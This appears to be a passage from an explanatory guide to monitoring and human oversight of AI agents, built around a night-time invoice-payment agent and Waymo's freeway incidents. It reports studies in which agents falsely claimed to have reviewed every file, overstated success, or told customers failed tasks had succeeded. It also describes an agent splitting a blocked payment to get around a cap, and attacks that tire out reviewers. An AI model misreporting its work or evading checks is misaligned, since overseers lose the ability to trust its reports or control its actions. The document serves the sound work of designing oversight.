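Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

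The record on freeways is much shorter. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo tested its cars on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads before offering freeway rides to passengers. In the simulations, its engineers varied the car's behaviour, other drivers' actions and the surrounding conditions. Waymo began driverless service on California freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars began driving into construction zones.

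| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars passed ramp closure signs and entered construction zones in Phoenix six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software |
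| 25 June | Freeway driving began to resume | All the vehicles had the new software by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times | Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Waymo added restrictions, and California banned its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November |

The account of events up to June comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. According to the report, the software had failed to recognise construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The later counts come from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which summarises a second filing.

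California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The incidents it cited included one on 6 November, when a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

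The 82% reduction and the freeway hazard can both be real because they concern different roads and different events. Waymo's comparison uses data through June and covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles to compare separately. The analysis also counts only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car. The 11 closed-lane entries in October and November caused no collisions, so they would not have changed the crash figures even if the analysis had included freeways.

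Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if the entries were independent, the chance of a collision could be as high as 24% per entry. They probably were not independent, because cars running the same software can misread the same row of cones, as seven did on one day in May. Unlike one driver's mistake, a fault in shared software can affect every car that reaches the closure until somebody closes the route or changes the software.

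A repair also needs testing. Federal investigators are examining whether a late 2025 software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. As of 20 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the closed-lane problem.

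Until there is enough evidence that a repair works, the operator can limit the conditions in which the system runs. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets, where the company measured the 82% reduction. During an earlier recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA. If the payment agent repeatedly misread partial deliveries, the company could likewise send those invoices to a clerk and let the agent continue with the rest.

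## Watching a running system

The company can't send partial deliveries to a clerk until it knows that the agent misreads them. Nobody is watching the agent at one in the morning, so somebody has to find the problem in the records afterwards.

### What to record

A good log lets an investigator reconstruct any payment without asking the agent about it or running it again, which could produce a different decision. For the printer paper invoice, the log might contain the following:

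| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Scheduled start at 1.00 a.m., with a run number |
| Input | Exact copies of the invoice, order and delivery note, and the approved list in force that night |
| Versions | The model, its instructions and the gate's rules |
| Proposed action | Pay £1,200 to the supplier's account |
| Check results | R1 and R2 passed; the judge model allowed R3, with its reason |
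| Effect | The bank's reference number and the amount it sent |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would add the plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that if a log omits something a rule depends on, nobody can determine afterwards whether the system kept the rule. If the company saves every payment but overwrites its approved list each week, it can't check whether the system kept R1 in any earlier week.

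Current tools often don't log retries, fallbacks or approvals. Suppose R2 blocks a payment of £6,000 and the agent then sends £3,000. If the log shows only the second payment, that payment looks routine, and an investigator has no reason to ask whether the agent was working around the cap.

The agent must also be unable to edit the log. Nian and colleagues rank the protections from none, through logs that accept only new entries and then hash chains, to logs with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code computed from the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. In their tests, checking each action and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is trivial for an agent that takes seven seconds per invoice. None of these protections prevents the software from writing a wrong entry.

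Even a complete log doesn't by itself show which step caused a failure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of failures in groups of agents, on which the best of three early automated methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

### Why the agent's own account is not evidence

Having the agent write a summary each morning would be easier. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how far such summaries can be trusted. They gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sets of files to review and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. The files fitted within every model's memory, and the instructions did not encourage cheating.

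The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though seeing a single distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A model judged the wording of the reports, but the figures for opened files come from the logs.

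Coding agents can also misreport their work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the unfaithful claims. In one case, an agent announced that all tasks were complete after two tests passed, although its code skipped a required step for some database tables.

An agent can also report a tool's output accurately and still be wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered how websites behaved, sometimes by forging a success message. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation and finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents declared nearly every altered task complete, and 54% to 85% of those tasks had failed.

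### Comparing payments with the bank statement

Accountants find such errors through reconciliation, which means comparing two records from different sources and explaining every difference. Ordinary code can match each line of the bank statement to a log entry by its reference number. A payment on the statement but not in the log may have bypassed the gate, or the bank may have received one request twice. A payment in the log but not on the statement never left the account. This check covers all 2,000 payments and does not depend on the agent's report.

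The bank statement reveals only errors that the bank has independent information about. When the agent paid £1,200 for the Danish invoice of 1,200 kroner, the log and the bank statement agreed, but the supplier's statement of account would show the overpayment. Both payments for the reissued printer paper invoice would also match the bank's records, but comparing them with the purchase order would show that the company had paid for 80 cartons and ordered 40. For R3, the company needs the warehouse's count.

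Some evidence suggests that independent checking makes false reports rarer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents told customers with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer service conversations. When airline agents failed, they told the customer they had succeeded 45% of the time, and retail agents did so 48% of the time. In telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. Advani treats the effect of checking as a hypothesis, because only one setting allowed it and that setting may have differed in other ways.

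Reconciliation can also detect faults late. If the bank's statement arrives at nine, a fault that began at one can affect the whole run before the comparison reveals it. An hourly comparison would limit the damage to about 500 payments.

### Reviewing a random sample

Some errors show up only when a person reads the documents. If two of the night's 2,000 payments are wrong and a clerk reviews 100 at random, the chance that the sample contains neither is

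(1,900/2,000) × (1,899/1,999) ≈ 90.2%

The clerk therefore has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one bad payment on a given night. On average it takes ten nights to see the first, by which time the agent has made about 20. To have a 95% chance of seeing one each night, the clerk would have to review about 1,550 payments, which defeats the purpose of the agent. These figures hold only if the clerk recognises an error on sight.

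Random review is much more likely to catch a fault that affects many payments at once. If a supplier's new layout causes 40 errors in one night, the same 100 reviews have an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

Random samples also give a rough estimate of the overall error rate. After 30 nights without finding an error, the company has 3,000 clean reviews. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which is two bad payments a night.

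### Reviewing the riskiest payments

The clerk can find more errors by first checking the payments most likely to be wrong, such as those to new suppliers or those on which two models disagree. *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts data from clinical trials, used disagreement between two agents to select 15.6% of its entries for review. These entries contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, whereas reviewing the same number of entries at random would have raised it to 93.0%.

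Advani trained a simple program to spot false reports of success from the words in each conversation. The 10% of conversations it rated most suspicious contained 72% of the false reports. The best judge model found 13% with the same amount of review, because judges tended to take a confident closing message as a sign that the agent had done the work. The program needs training examples from the business that uses it. It did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

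If a similar score put half of the bad payments among the clerk's 100, the chance of seeing at least one of the night's two would rise from 10% to 75%. The work would be tedious, because with only two bad payments a night, at least 98 of the clerk's 100 would be fine. By comparison, half of the conversations that Advani's program flagged at the 10% level were false alarms.

Risk-based review can miss the same kind of error every night. The Danish invoice came from an established supplier and was for an ordinary amount, so a score based on those features would never select it. The company also can't estimate its overall error rate from payments it chose for being unusual. It could have the clerk review the 80 riskiest payments and 20 chosen at random from the rest. If one bad payment a night always looked safe, the clerk would find one in the random sample only after about 96 nights on average.

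### Detecting gradual change

An agent can also get slightly worse without any single night looking alarming. Suppose the reconciliation normally finds an average of 20 differences a night, mostly trivial ones such as bank charges, with a standard deviation of 5. An ordinary control chart raises an alarm when one night's count is more than three standard deviations from the average, so above 35 or below 5. If the average rises to 25, most nights will still fall within those limits.

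A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over many nights. With the settings in *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a quality control textbook, the company would subtract 22.5 from each night's count and add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. The 22.5 is halfway between the normal average and the higher one it wants to detect. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds 25, or five standard deviations. In this example the average rises on night 4:

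| Night | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | 18 | 23 | 20 | 27 | 24 | 29 | 22 | 26 | 28 | 23 | 27 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 6 | 12.5 | 12 | 15.5 | 21 | 21.5 | 26 |

The alarm comes on night 11, the eighth night of the problem, although no night came close to 35. The next table gives the average number of nights until an alarm, using the textbook's figures for charts that detect both rises and falls.

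| Rise in the nightly average | Ordinary chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 2.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 5 | 44 | 10 |
| 15 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects small changes far sooner and large ones slightly later, so many factories run both. Small changes still take a long time to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses a cumulative sum to detect when a company hosting AI models starts giving worse answers, notes that the delay grows with one over the square of the change. Halving the change makes the delay about four times as long, which is close to the increase from 10 nights to 38 in the table. These averages assume independent nights and a known normal level. Underestimating the usual variation leads to more false alarms.

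The chart also needs a signal that reflects real errors. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how well three older or smaller models kept track of budgets, stock and similar records through conversations of 100 messages. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five messages to 8% in the last 20. Meanwhile, the similarity in wording between its repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model can reason consistently from a wrong balance, so a dashboard of such scores would have looked reassuring. Accuracy stayed much higher when software supplied the correct current state with each message in place of the earlier conversation, which is a good reason to keep the payment agent's totals in a ledger.

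The errors also began so early that the monitor had no healthy period to learn from. The company should set the monitor's normal level from nights that somebody has checked.

Şenol calculated how much data such a monitor needs. If accuracy is normally 80%, a single test on 20 answers can reliably detect only drops of about 24 percentage points or more. With 360 answers, pooled from 18 conversations, it can detect drops of about 5 points. Pooling all the night's invoices would also help the company detect smaller drops, but it could hide a serious fault that affects only one small supplier.

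### From an incident to a corrected rule

Suppose reconciliation shows that the agent has paid a supplier twice. The company first holds similar invoices or, if it can't tell which are affected, uses the stop control. It then searches the log for other payments with the same pattern and asks for refunds. After that, it finds the cause and changes a rule to prevent a repeat.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates this sequence. A person writes rules that each name a tool whose use triggers a check, describe an incident in plain language, and give instructions for fixing it. In one example, the check runs each time a programming agent executes code, and looks for a sensitive file copied into an unprotected folder. If it finds one, the agent deletes the copy, confirms that no others remain and ends its task. The agent then writes a new rule that blocks future plans to copy files from system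 folders into users' folders.

The researchers tested AIR on agents that wrote code, worked in a simulated home or used a web browser, all running GPT-5. Detection rates were above 90% in all three settings. To see whether the new rules prevented repeats, they ran the same tasks three times:

| Setting | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 |
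| Simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 |
| Web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

This shows that the rules stop known incidents from recurring, which is useful, but it gives little evidence about new kinds of incident. The researchers had also written the detection rules from the benchmarks' own lists of risks. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks in the home and browser settings, but with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 3.5%, which would mean 70 invoices wrongly flagged each night. The checks made harmless tasks take at least 40% longer.

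AIR checks for incidents after the agent has acted, and many of the coding incidents could not be reversed. For a payment, most of the benefit would come from the new rule written after the incident. Somebody should test that rule on past invoices first, because a rule based on one bad payment may block many good ones. When Xiao and colleagues had a model write the detection and repair rules too, some were too narrow or too broad, and others specified impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

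A corrected rule also needs checking in real use. Pan and colleagues recommend FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system), a method from older engineering fields. The company records each failure with its severity, cause, system version and correction. It treats a new model or a tighter gate as a repair and compares failure rates before and after. If double payments used to occur on one night in ten, the company would need about 30 nights without one to be reasonably confident that the repair had worked. If the repair had done nothing, a run that long would happen by luck only about 4% of the time.

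### Why incident stories give no failure rate

Published accounts of agents deleting databases show how such failures happen and which controls were missing. They can't establish how often deletions happen, because that requires a count of all runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. They also leave out failures that nobody noticed and incidents that companies did not disclose.

A count of events can mislead if it isn't adjusted for how much the system was used. In the California self-driving records that Pan and colleagues analysed, Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's cars had driven much farther. Their rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, about one-seventh of Zoox's 0.593.

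For agents, the equivalent of miles could be hours of work, tool calls or payments. There are no public records of these totals, so Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify causes. The payment company can calculate its own failure rate if its log also records the payments that went right.

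## Decisions that must still reach a person

Comparing the night's payments with the bank statement finds mistakes only after the money has left. That is good enough for a £1,200 overpayment that the supplier will refund, but some decisions do irreversible harm. The company has to identify those decisions in advance, escalate them to a person, and give that person a realistic chance of catching a mistake.

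### Testing the usual criteria

The usual reasons for escalating a decision are that it is irreversible, could do severe harm, has a legal effect on someone, or is new to the system.

Irreversibility alone is too broad a test for which decisions a person must review. A bank transfer is hard to recall, so the test would send all 2,000 invoices to a clerk every night. It would also miss some harmful decisions. An agency that wrongly stops someone's benefit can repay the money a year later, but by then the person may have lost their home. Irreversibility matters most for deciding when to review. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal article, warns that stop switches and rollbacks may not work when an agent's actions are irreversible, which leaves approval beforehand as the only useful review.

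When only money is at stake, a company can calculate whether a review is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the payment is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *c* the cost of the review. The review pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Five minutes of a clerk's time at £20 an hour costs £1.67. If the clerk catches 80% of errors, reviewing a £1,200 invoice is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is above about 0.17%. The agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, or 0.1%, so reviewing an average invoice isn't worthwhile. At the same error rate, a £12,000 invoice is well worth checking. If the company could always recover a wrong payment with £50 of effort, the loss *L* would be only £50, and review would be worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeded about 4%.

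This formula counts only the company's losses. Suppose the agent concludes that a supplier forged a delivery note and reports it to the police. The report costs the company almost nothing, but a false one could ruin the supplier. Asking whether a decision has a legal effect on someone helps identify cases like this, where the harm falls mainly on people other than the system's owner.

An unfamiliar case, such as an invoice in a language the company never tested, is a reason to doubt the agent, but its unfamiliarity doesn't show how much harm a mistake would do. A system can also make serious mistakes in familiar cases, as happened tens of thousands of times at Michigan's benefits agency.

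For the payment agent, the company might settle on these rules:

| Decision | Main reason | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pay £1,200 when all the records agree | Low expected loss | The agent pays |
| Pay £12,000 | Severity | A manager approves it first |
| Pay for "38 ctns, 2 to follow" | No record settles it | A clerk decides in the morning |
| Add a supplier's new bank account | It affects every later payment | A clerk phones a number already on file |
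| Raise a daily cap | It weakens a check | Only the finance manager can do it |
| Report a supplier for fraud | Legal effect | A person investigates and decides |

New bank accounts and higher caps need approval because either change loosens the check on every payment that follows, even though it may look minor and be easy to reverse. None of the usual criteria fully captures this effect. The agent should never complete the last three decisions in the table unattended, whatever its error rate.

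### What triggers an escalation

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two triggers for human review. Designers can specify in advance that certain actions need review, such as any payment above £10,000. The software that coordinates the agents can also request review when it detects a pattern such as unusual behaviour or rising costs.

The agent can also ask for help. Anthropic classified the reasons Claude Code stopped during 500,000 turns of work. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In the Princeton tests, agents' confidence ratings often did little to distinguish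 right answers from wrong ones. The company using the agent should therefore have ordinary code escalate the cases the company can define, and treat the agent's own requests for help as an additional safeguard.

An escalation doesn't have to stop the work. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a programming agent that sorts each proposed action into one of three groups. Some actions go ahead silently, some go ahead but are listed for later inspection, and the rest wait for the developer. In the paper's survey of 21 software engineers, 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

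Hedwig uses past approvals and refusals to learn when to stop for approval. In a small test with 11 file changes, a judge model labelled four as changes a cautious developer would want to see. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, stopped for two of the four. For a permissive developer, who needed to see none, Hedwig still stopped four times.

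If software learns from approvals when to escalate a payment, a tired clerk who approves everything may teach it to escalate too rarely. The company should count an approval as evidence only if a later check confirms that the payment was right.

### What the reviewer needs to see

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality.

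Showing reviewers the agent's recommendation first can weaken their review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on anchoring, which found that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. This effect contributes to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

The effect can be large even among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong.

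For the printer paper, the software could first show the clerk the delivery note, the order and any warehouse count, and ask how many cartons arrived. It would show the agent's answer only after the clerk enters a number. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but it gives the company a second judgement that isn't based on the agent's. The screen should also explain the consequences of each choice, such as a late fee for holding the invoice past Friday.

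### How many cases one person can judge

A person who receives too many cases stops judging them properly. In the Claude Code study described earlier, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Users also remove permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how this affects safety, using 125 actions by programming agents, weighted towards difficult cases. An AI model scored each action's risk, and the software escalated those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer judged cases perfectly up to a set capacity, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would therefore reach the minimum at case 65.

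A low escalation rate lets dangerous actions through unreviewed, while a high one wears out the reviewer. The safest rate was somewhere in between:

| Cases before the reviewer tires | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | If everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results depend on the assumption that the reviewer tires in this way, so they don't show the best rate for real people. The failure rates are also high partly because the cases were difficult and the risk score was weak. Still, the study shows that escalating more isn't always the safe choice.

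An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the policy escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a policy that escalated 26%, the success rate stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster could try this on the payment company by sending dozens of odd but genuine invoices before a false one.

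Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. It labeled 87 safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 as the "cautious" one. Human reviewers might differ more or less than that, but the company should decide how much risk it accepts before asking clerks to apply that decision.

The company has to compare the number of cases the agent escalates with the time a clerk has to review them. Suppose the clerk has two hours a day and needs five minutes to review each case carefully, which is enough time for 24 cases. If the agent escalates 2% of its 2,000 daily invoices, 40 cases arrive each day. After ten working days, 160 cases are waiting, and clearing them would take the clerk nearly seven more working days even if no new ones arrived. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference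 between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the load exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The company should also track how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the agent.

The same framework recommends planting known errors among the cases to see whether reviewers catch them. If the company plants 20 bad invoices and the clerk catches 16, the clerk's catch rate is about 80%. If the clerk also finds eight real errors, there were probably about ten, and the clerk missed about two. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Software must also block payment of any planted invoice that the clerk approves.

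### What happens if nobody answers

Every escalation needs a deadline and a default outcome if no one answers in time. If the software treats silence as approval, no person has made the decision. The payment agent can hold the invoice, remind the clerk and then contact a second person before the payment is due. If neither answers, the invoice stays unpaid and the company accepts the late fee.

Refusing isn't always the safer default, as the housing benefit example showed. An agency should choose its default by asking who would suffer if it were wrong and how long that person could wait.

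The person the decision is about may also not reply. They may have moved, be ill or never have seen the message, so their silence isn't evidence against them.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Regulators require human involvement to be meaningful, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), so adding a token reviewer is not enough to avoid the rule.

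In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculated credit scores that banks used to decide on loans. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't take the score outside Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal.

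The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text among EU governments appeared to drop this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament start once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The current Article 22 applies until a new law passes.

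The UK has already relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

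The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many that decide on public benefits, credit or job applications. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers detect faults, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system in a safe state, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. It requires human approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as a face match. At least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

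The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious enough risk, and it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

None of these three articles applies yet. The EU postponed the rules in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were late. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply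 by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

Two US rules show how oversight works when people are too slow to approve each action. The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the agency enforced against Knight Capital, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be errors. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, but some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt.

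| Rule | Approval before the act | Ability to intervene | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A person must be meaningfully involved unless an exception applies | Not specified | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Not for most decisions | Not specified | On request |
| AI Act Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Only for remote biometric identification | Required from December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs must make it possible |
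| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | By software, not a person | Through the broker's own controls | Yearly review of the controls |
| Directive 3000.09 | For the weapon, not each shot | Depends on the design and use | Not the main requirement |

The payment agent falls outside most of these rules because paying invoices isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list and the GDPR protects individuals rather than companies. But a self-employed supplier is an individual, and a decision to stop paying one could significantly affect them.

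### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records and flagged differences. The claimants in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a Michigan Supreme Court case, described what happened next. The system sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online benefits account, which many people no longer checked. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system issued a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

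A state review of 22,427 automated fraud findings concluded that 93% were wrong. A later, larger review, reported by Charette (2018) in IEEE Spectrum, found that 85% of the 40,195 findings the system made by itself were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had some involvement. Those two groups included about 44,000 false findings, made in less than two years.

The error rate was much lower when people were involved, but they may have handled different kinds of case, so this doesn't prove that they caused the improvement. Their 44% error rate was still far too high for accusations of fraud. It suggests that staff often accepted what the system flagged, or had too little information to correct it.

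In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, nine years after MiDAS started.

Three of the four criteria could easily have missed these cases. The agency could refund the money, many of the sums were small by its standards, and unreported earnings are a familiar problem in unemployment benefits. The fourth, legal effect on the claimant, clearly indicated that a person should have decided. The agency also chose the wrong default by treating a missing answer as proof of intent.

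### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is reducing human review in stages. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a state-approved pilot began on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a wrong choice can do.

A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it. After that, a physician only audits a weekly sample.

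By the rule of three, if the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. If the physician finds none in 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. An AI that makes an error for one patient in 200 has a 61% chance of getting through the first stage without an error, and an 8% chance of getting through both. These figures assume that the physician recognises every error, which the mammography study gives reason to doubt.

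Between the 101st and the 500th patient, a patient may start the wrong treatment before the physician reviews the decision. This delay is reasonable if the harm ends soon after the treatment stops, but not for a drug that could cause lasting damage within days. The later stages also need information from patients, since a prescription that looks sensible can still cause a bad reaction.

### Whether a person must decide

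Supporters of human decisions argue that a person can listen to an explanation that isn't in the data. A MiDAS claimant might have said an employer had reported the wrong dates, but a fixed questionnaire left little room for that. A person can also refuse to apply a rule to a case the people who wrote it didn't foresee, and has to answer for the decision.

Critics reply that a reviewer often has no real control. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that AI agents require more than humans in the loop, and discusses auditing, real-time monitoring and steering. The World Economic Forum article adds that reviewers gradually lose the skill that review depends on. Lawyers learn to notice a missing clause by drafting contracts, so one who spends two years checking AI drafts instead may lose that ability.

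A person who reviews decisions in name only may also take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking away from the road, but her job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring over long periods.

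It is still unclear how well people oversee agents in ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of the research is conceptual or uses artificial tasks. Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that people can watch an agent and interrupt it instead of approving every step. Experienced users let the agent run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This requires someone to be watching, so it can't replace approval when an agent runs unattended.

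The two positions are compatible if human review is judged by what the reviewer can do. A clerk is a safeguard when given 20 held invoices, the original documents and the authority to refuse payment, but not when given 300 invoices and only an "approve" button. An agency that lacks the resources to review its fraud accusations properly should make fewer of them rather than just have someone sign off on each one.

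The records should show who was responsible for the review process as well as for each decision. As evidence of oversight, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looks for a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route and a record of what happened. It says an organisational chart does not prove oversight. The company should also record who set the £10,000 threshold, who chose the default for unanswered cases and who decided how many cases each clerk would get. Otherwise an investigation of a bad payment may stop at the clerk who approved it.
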